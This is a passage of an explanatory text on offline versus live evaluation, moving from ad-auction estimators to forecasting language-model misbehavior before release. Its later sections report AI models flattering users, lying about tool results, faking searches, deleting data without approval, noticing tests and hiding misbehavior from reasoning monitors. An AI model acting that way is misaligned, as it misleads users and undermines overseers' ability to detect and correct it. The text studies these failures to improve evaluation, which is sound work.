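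Suppose the estimate is 0.30 clicks per page, W is 0.98 and no page gets more than 2 clicks. The true value is then between 0.30 and 0.34. This *inner* interval reflects poor overlap, and the practical way to narrow it is to randomize more widely. The *outer* interval reflects sampling error, and collecting data from more pages will narrow it. Engineers can compare the two intervals to decide which kind of data to collect next.

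The causal graph can narrow the inner interval without new data. Suppose we want to estimate the effect of halving the reserves, and a page would have shown the same slate for any multiplier below 1.1. Weighting by the multiplier gives the page a weight of 57 if its multiplier was 0.4 and 0.05 if it was 1, although the user saw the same ads either way. Weighting by the probability of the slate gives the page a weight of about 1.5 in both cases. This works for clicks because the reserve can affect them only through the slate. Revenue also depends on prices, so the weights for revenue have to include the prices of the ads that users clicked.

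Adjusting for the time of day can also reduce noise. Clicks vary much more over a day than between two versions of the system, so subtracting the number of clicks expected at each hour gives a more precise estimate of the difference between versions. This adjustment adds no bias, because neither version affects the time.

Bottou and colleagues then used such estimates to choose settings. They randomized both the reserves and an exponent that controls how strongly the click estimates affect the rank score, and collected another 12 million pages. Their method maximizes the lower end of the inner interval, so moving to settings that the data barely cover does not improve the objective. Replaying the auctions with users simulated by the click model would be a poor way to choose the exponent, because the exponent is there to compensate for uncertainty in that model.

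### When users and advertisers react

These estimates describe how Bing would have performed if nobody had reacted to the change. Under this *isolation assumption*, as Bottou and colleagues call it, what happens on one page doesn't affect any other page, and users' intents and advertisers' offers keep coming from the same distribution. Over longer periods this is false, because people who see irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads, and advertisers revise their bids when their costs or results change. These are performative effects, and records collected before the change can't show them.

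The live check couldn't reveal them either, because the researchers assigned individual pages to the different versions, so the same person could see lower reserves on one page and ordinary ones on the next. They chose this design to match the isolation assumption. The close agreement is therefore good evidence for the estimator, but it doesn't show how users would react to a permanent change.

Bottou and colleagues recommend watching other measures for signs of trouble, such as human ratings of ad relevance and the benefit advertisers get from clicks on their ads. When the researchers tuned the auction, they maximized the estimated value of the ads to advertisers and limited the average number of mainline ads. Maximizing Bing's immediate revenue could have raised prices without improving the ads.

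They also propose a way to include advertisers' reactions. It assumes that the company changes a setting θ so slowly that advertisers have always had time to adjust. An advertiser who values each click at V chooses the bid b that maximizes V·Y − Z, where Y is the expected number of clicks and Z is their total cost. At the best bid, a small change brings no benefit, so

V · ∂Y/∂b = ∂Z/∂b

If a slightly higher bid would bring 10 more clicks for $15 more, a click must be worth $1.50 to that advertiser. The company can't randomize bids, because advertisers expect to pay according to the bids they entered. It can randomize the click estimate instead, which changes the slate in the same way because the rank score is the bid multiplied by the click estimate.

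Once the company knows what clicks are worth to each advertiser, it can work out how the best bids would shift after a small change in θ. The full effect on revenue R is

dR/dθ = ∂R/∂θ + Σ (∂R/∂bₐ) · (dbₐ/dθ), summed over advertisers a

The isolation assumption keeps only the first term, the effect on revenue at current bids. Suppose a 1 percent increase in the reserve price would raise revenue by 0.5 percent if bids stayed the same, but advertisers then lower their bids, which reduces revenue by 0.3 percent. The net gain is 0.2 percent. The method covers only small changes and advertisers with enough data, and it omits advertisers who might start bidding because of the change. Bottou and colleagues suggest extending it to users, which would require experiments on how people respond to better or worse ads, but they describe the full program as unrealized.

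### How often offline estimates agree with live trials

Choosing several products at once is harder than setting one reserve price. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released records of 103 million ads from the advertising company Criteo. Each ad showed one to six products, and the records include the probability of each selection. Correct importance weights should average 1, which can be checked without a live trial. For a policy that picks products uniformly at random, the weights averaged 0.98 for one-product ads and 0.93 for two-product ads, and both 99 percent confidence intervals excluded 1. The rare records with enormous weights were mostly missing from the data. For six-product ads, the least likely selection had a probability of less than one in 2 quadrillion. Lefortier and colleagues limited their benchmark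 to one-product ads.

*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares offline estimates with live trials at Netflix. It estimates how much engagement the homepage would lose if a particular row of titles were removed and the recommender put its next-best choice there. The estimates use logged probabilities from a system that deliberately explores different choices. Across 11 live trials that removed rows, they explained 82 percent of the variation in the measured losses, though with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 95 percent. The researchers also tried several estimators before choosing one, so the 82 percent may be too high.

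In most ad auctions, the ad with the highest score always wins. The logging policy is therefore deterministic, and inverse propensity scoring can never rate a new policy above the old one. But an ad with a given score still wins some auctions and loses others, depending on its rivals. In *Breaking Determinism*, Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025) at the South Korean company NAVER model the distribution of rival scores to estimate an ad's chance of winning, and use that in place of the missing propensity. In a two-week live trial, their method correctly predicted the direction of changes in click rate 92 percent of the time.

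This works in practice, but the substitute isn't the probability from a randomized choice. If rivals bid more for searches by people who are ready to buy, an ad's wins will come disproportionately from other searches. The user's intent would then confound the estimate, as it did in the Bing click table. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the modeled distribution can bias the results.

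Offline estimates do much worse when the candidates are nearly equal. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) evaluated five ad-ranking policies at Meta that had each served live traffic. The system has many stages and doesn't log the probabilities of its choices, so they trained a classifier to tell which policy an ad came from and used its output to give more weight to old records that resembled the candidates' choices. Over 50 random subsamples of the data, their best estimator picked the true winner 44 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for inverse propensity scoring with weights from the same classifier and 20 percent for guessing. All the subsamples came from one experiment with the same five policies, so these rates may not hold for other candidates.

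The more accurate estimator didn't always lead to better choices. Inverse propensity scoring was off by about 4 percent on average, compared with 12 percent for the reweighted reward model. But choosing by inverse propensity scoring lost an average of 0.8 percentage points in click rate, compared with 0.24 for the reward model. An error that raises every candidate's estimate equally doesn't change their order, but a smaller error that affects candidates differently can. Under the reward model, the top two candidates swapped places in 24 of the 50 subsamples, and Malmir and colleagues concluded that choosing between them needed a live trial.

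They also derive a rule for deciding when a trial is necessary. For each candidate, they estimate the share of its choices that have little support in the logs. With unlimited data, an accurate model and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from picking the wrong candidate is at most twice the largest such share. This bound is very cautious. In their simulations with the most overlap, the average share was 12 percent, so the bound was at least 24 percentage points, but the actual average loss with the reweighted model rounded to zero.

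Airbnb's engineers found evaluation from logs too inaccurate to choose candidates for live trials, partly because a new ranking method evaluated this way can only reorder the listings that the old one showed. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes two faster online tests. *Interleaving* mixes the results of two ranking methods in one list and records which method's listings people book. In 29 comparisons, it matched the direction of the live trial's effect 82 percent of the time, and the sizes of the effects had a correlation of 0.6. It needed about one-fiftieth of the live trial's traffic. The second test shows users one method's ranking and calculates where the other method would have placed the listing they booked. Over 30 experiments, its results had a correlation of 0.65 with those of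 live trials.

These tests randomize real users, so 82 percent is a useful comparison for methods that rely on old logs. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the live trials, and some comes from the test itself. For example, one ranking method gave up a little booking appeal to serve a second goal. This had no effect on bookings in the live trial, but in the mixed list its listings lost to the more attractive ones beside them.

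Other work makes live trials more informative. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, studied which offline scores track clicks and sales at the retailer OTTO by using one model to serve several test groups, each with different offline scores. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) applies off-policy methods to the trial's own data. If two recommenders would make the same choice for most users, an analysis that accounts for this overlap can measure their difference more precisely.

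### Choosing a proxy by its effect

A platform also has to decide what its ranking should optimize. Alibaba wants its shopping search to increase how much each person spends over several days, but the search has to score individual products. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to combine 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or a large purchase, into one proxy score per product. A second model, the critic, predicts a user's spending over four days from the user's characteristics and the average proxy score of the products they saw.

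A predictive approach would choose the proxy that goes with the highest predicted spending. But people who are about to spend a lot may also see products with high scores, whatever the ranking does. The researchers instead looked for the proxy whose increase would raise spending the most:

relative effect = [average predicted spending if the proxy rises 5% − average predicted spending now] / average predicted spending now

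The relative effect was 0.022 for the predictive objective, 0.031 for the causal objective and 0.053 for the final method. The last figure means the critic predicted that a 5 percent rise in the final proxy would increase spending by 5.3 percent.

These figures are weaker evidence for the causal objective than they seem. The final method adds a second objective. It adjusts the proxy and users' spending for the users' characteristics, then rewards the proxy for ranking users in the same order as their spending. That objective reached 0.048 on its own. The researchers regard it as a more stable approximation to the causal objective, but it measures an adjusted association. The critic that guided training also produced the figures, so optimization may have inflated them, as it inflates reward-model scores. The estimates can be interpreted causally only if the recorded characteristics capture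 the main confounders.

A 41-day live trial avoids these problems. The new proxy increased sales value by 0.36 percent, clicks by 0.36 percent and purchases by 0.12 percent compared with ranking by the usual estimate of sales value. These results support the complete method, but the trial had no group that used the predictive objective, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the causal objective. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also note that the trial doesn't validate the critic's estimate of the effect. They suggest randomly varying how strongly the proxy influences the ranking, much as the Bing researchers varied the reserve.

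### What live trials leave out

A live trial measures only the effects that appear while it runs. Alibaba's trial lasted 41 days and its proxy targeted four days of spending, so a change that slowly reduced users' trust could have passed the trial. Bottou and colleagues expect the small effects of individual pages on users and advertisers to become measurable only after some weeks.

Trials can also mislead when the two groups affect each other. Suppose a booking site has 100 rooms for a weekend and will fill all of them. Users who see a new ranking find rooms faster and book 60, leaving 40 for an equally large control group. The trial shows 50 percent more bookings with the new ranking, but the site would still fill only 100 rooms if everyone saw it. Advertising has the same problem, because several advertisers compete in each auction and their bids apply to both groups. Bottou and colleagues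 think it is probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at the same time.

New products, films and ads raise a different difficulty. A live trial can include the ones that exist when it runs, but old logs contain no outcomes for anything added since, so any estimate of its value has to come from a predictor. London and Joachims (2020), in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, show that, even with exact logging probabilities, the doubly robust estimator's bias is then

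Σ π(a | x) · [predicted reward − true reward], summed over the new actions a and averaged over situations x

If a new policy recommends new films 20 percent of the time and the predictor overrates those films by 10 points, the estimate of the policy's value will be 2 points too high, no matter how many old records there are.

London and Joachims suggest training the predictor on old records weighted to resemble the new policy's choices. This is difficult when developers use the predictor to find the new policy, because the right weights depend on a policy that doesn't exist yet. London and Joachims therefore propose weighting the records to resemble the choices of an intermediate policy that can already choose the new actions. The resulting predictor may be good enough if the final policy is similar to the intermediate one.

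## Deployed systems: language model releases

A language model can do well in a live trial because users like it, yet still serve them badly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained its April update and why its tests missed the model's sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's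 early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the model more sycophantic because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

A hypothetical example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower on the primary signal and 0.6 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 20 percent of the total weight, flattery lowers the overall score by 0.04 points. At 30 percent, it raises the score by 0.04 points, so the optimizer starts to produce it. If the weight begins at 10 percent and two changes each add 10 percentage points, either change would pass a test by itself, but the combination would fail.

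OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured flattery. The small number of users who tried the new version in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, though they didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

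The best-supported explanation is a gap between what users approve of and what is good for them. If training had mainly exploited errors in a prediction of approval, approval should have been disappointing in the live trial, but it seemed to rise. The trial couldn't reveal the gap because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data used as a reward in training. Better causal inference wouldn't have helped, because the problem was the choice of approval as the outcome, and a randomized trial can already estimate a model's effect on approval correctly.

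An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, praise that pleases someone on the first day may mislead them over a month. Neither account measures such longer-term effects or reports results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

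### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery to its launch process. The next failure may be one that nobody has thought to test for. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, therefore start from ordinary conversations. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
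2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, counts the known kinds. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader counts misbehavior in real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only the versions that reason before answering, and left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviors. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine mostly involve dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned.

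Real conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may follow a different policy than it would in deployment, and the test then evaluates the wrong policy. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests.

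### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's usual safety test predicted whether a type of harmful content would become more or less common. The usual test is a set of difficult prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, because no model gave an unsafe answer to any prompt about extremism. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

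Whether a rate will rise or fall is easier to predict than the rate itself, because comparing two simulations cancels errors that affect both. The simulated harassment rates were 34 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 and 29 for GPT-5.2, while the real rates were 70 and 56. The simulated rates were about half the real ones, but the simulated and real rates both fell from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

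| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was a success. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

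A simple alternative to the simulation is to forecast that each behavior will stay at its old rate in GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored both forecasts by averaging −log(the probability that the forecast gave to what the grader found) over all replies, so a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse, and their test gave no evidence of an overall improvement (p = 0.66). The simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts almost cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall.

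The simulation beat the old rates on 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the other 9. The way the behaviors are grouped partly explains this pattern. By definition, the old rates are off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second, so any forecast with a moderate error everywhere would tend to beat them in the first group and do worse in the second. Developers also can't know before the release which behaviors belong to which group.

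OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates of model behaviors in 60 forecasts for three releases. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the paper gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. But much of the correlation arises because behaviors that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. For the 20 behaviors of GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

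Williams and colleagues made only some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected two mistakes that had both made the alternatives look worse than they were. In the comparison with rates predicted from difficult prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the first forecasts, 0.006 for the second and 0.047 after the corrections. They say the last result shouldn't count as confirmation.

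In all of these comparisons, the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so misbehavior it can't detect is missing from both. Close agreement therefore shows only that the simulation predicted the grader's flags. Checking whether those flags are right requires trusted labels, as with the calibrated judges discussed earlier.

The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has had one success, in a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, where it would have found calculator hacking before the model's release. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misbehavior occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times.

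### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated the two sources by also running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Let S(old) be its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations and S(new) its simulated rate on its own. Then

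forecast / actual rate = [S(old) / S(new)] × [S(new) / actual rate]

The first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel, so if using old conversations doubles the estimate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the error for calculator hacking must include an environment error of at least a factor of 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from what serves users, a mismatch they have since fixed.

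The researchers were somewhat surprised that old conversations mattered less. A likely reason is that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models released only about three months apart. People would have asked for much the same things, and GPT-5.2's replies would have resembled what GPT-5.4 would have written. The researchers warn against expecting the same result after a large jump in what models can do. The comparison also takes place inside the flawed simulation, so if the simulation rarely triggers a behavior, the researchers can't learn much about it by changing the conversations.

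For a typical behavior, the rate varied more within a single model's release than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using the most recent ones might work better.

### Simulated tools and public conversations

An agent's environment is the hardest to reproduce because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and services. To avoid testing on live systems, Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tool responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

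The simulator could consult the original conversation and a database of past tool responses, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and had read-only access to network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, about what guessing would give.

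This shows only that one judge found the responses plausible. They could still be wrong, as when a simulator invents a believable error message for a command that would really have deleted a file. The original conversation also gives the simulator less useful information the more the new agent's actions differ from the original agent's. In a better test of accuracy, GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehavior on these tasks were close to its rates in real use.

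Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five models this way. The public conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly the real rate, even though their original replies came from much older models. But the predictions were imprecise, with 95 percent falling within a factor of 11 of the actual rates, and errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most connected with agents. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and few of them resemble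 the tasks people now give to agents.

### A new reply to an old history

Deployment Simulation is a form of off-policy evaluation that avoids most of the usual weighting. Let h be the history of a conversation up to the user's latest message, and let m(h, y) be 1 if the grader flags reply y and 0 otherwise. If D₀(h) is the distribution of histories under the old model π₀, and D(h) the distribution under the new model π, then

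forecast = Σ D₀(h) · π(y | h) · m(h, y)

actual rate = Σ D(h) · π(y | h) · m(h, y)

The reply comes from the new model in both formulas, so it needs no importance weight. The history in the forecast comes from the old model, and to correct for this, developers would have to weight each history by D(h)/D₀(h). If users respond to the same text in the same way, this ratio is the product of the importance weights of all the model's earlier replies. It is 1 for the first message of a conversation but becomes unmanageable after a few long replies. Deployment Simulation leaves out this weight, which keeps the variance low but introduces a bias.

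Suppose a user complains about a colleague and then asks for advice. The old model takes the user's side in its first reply 10 percent of the time, and the new model does so 50 percent of the time. A user who has received support proposes revenge, and the new model endorses the plan in 10 percent of those cases. Otherwise it gives bad advice only 1 percent of the time. With the old model's first replies in the history, the simulated rate of bad second replies is

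0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

The actual rate is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

The actual value is almost three times the forecast, even though the simulation samples each second reply correctly. In a longer conversation, each agreeable reply can make the next request more extreme, so the error grows.

A test with a fixed history can't show a feedback loop. Agents can create one without any user. For example, a customer-service agent might note which replies ended calls fastest and imitate them. It may gradually settle on replies that make callers give up. Every reply could pass a test on its own, but without any further training, the loop selects the harmful ones just as an optimizer selects a reward model's errors.

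Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. OpenAI does run separate tests in which a simulated, adversarial user reacts to each reply, and its safety report, or system card, for GPT-5.6 includes results for both kinds of test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than the older GPT-5.1 on single replies to a fixed set of difficult prompts about self-harm (94.5 versus 92.6 percent), but lower in the simulated conversations (85.6 versus 90.4 percent). The two tests use different prompts, so feedback may not fully explain the difference.

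The forecast also assumes that people bring the same requests to the new model, which is a version of the isolation assumption from the Bing study. A more capable model may attract uses that are missing from the old conversations. If these new uses make up 10 percent of traffic, and the model misbehaves 100 times per 100,000 replies in them and 10 times per 100,000 elsewhere, the overall rate is 19 per 100,000, almost twice a forecast of 10. Reweighting the old conversations cannot correct this error, because they do not overlap with the new uses.

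Simulations can also miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10 percent chance of containing even one. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for this. That would help with rare failures on familiar requests, but not with failures that only new abilities make possible.

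### When the forecast becomes a target

OpenAI has already used findings from these simulations to guide fixes and release decisions. This is a good reason to run them, but it makes them harder to use as forecasts. If a forecast leads developers to fix a problem, the original estimate no longer applies to the model they release, and they have to run the simulation again.

Picking the model version with the lowest simulated rate of misbehavior also brings back the selection bias described earlier. If 20 versions all have a true rate of 20 per 100,000 replies, and developers test each on 100,000 simulated replies, the lowest count will average about 12, which is 40 percent too low. Testing the chosen version on fresh conversations removes this bias.

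Training a model to lower its simulated rates would be riskier. The training could reduce the misbehavior, or it could shift it into forms that the grader misses. Neither fresh conversations nor the check after release would show which had happened, because both use the same grader. The predicted and measured rates could match and both be far too low. To detect this, developers need human labels or a second grader that they have kept out of training and decisions about the model.

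### Forecasts for later releases

OpenAI's later forecasts have been harder to check. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI included predicted rates and warned that they sometimes have significant biases. By the time of GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare GPT-5.5's real rates with those predictions. It said it would prioritize such comparisons in future.

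For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, OpenAI forecast about the same overall amount of harmful content as for GPT-5.5. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40 percent. The statistical test can flag up to one in ten unchanged behaviors by chance, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many behaviors.

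A simulation of Codex use inside OpenAI predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of Sol. This supports the method for agents, but some of the simulated histories came from a near-final version of Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on an older model's histories.

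OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's for seriously unwanted actions, a difference too large to be due to chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. The rate was 0.76 percent in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol.

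That check and the grader both depend on what the models write down while reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehavior in its reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehavior being harder to detect. Separate tests measured the consequences of each model's actions in realistic office software. Astra caused harmful outcomes in 3.4 percent of cases and Sol in 18.8 percent. Astra therefore probably does behave better, but the tasks were deliberately difficult, so the results can't be used to estimate how much better it behaves in ordinary use.
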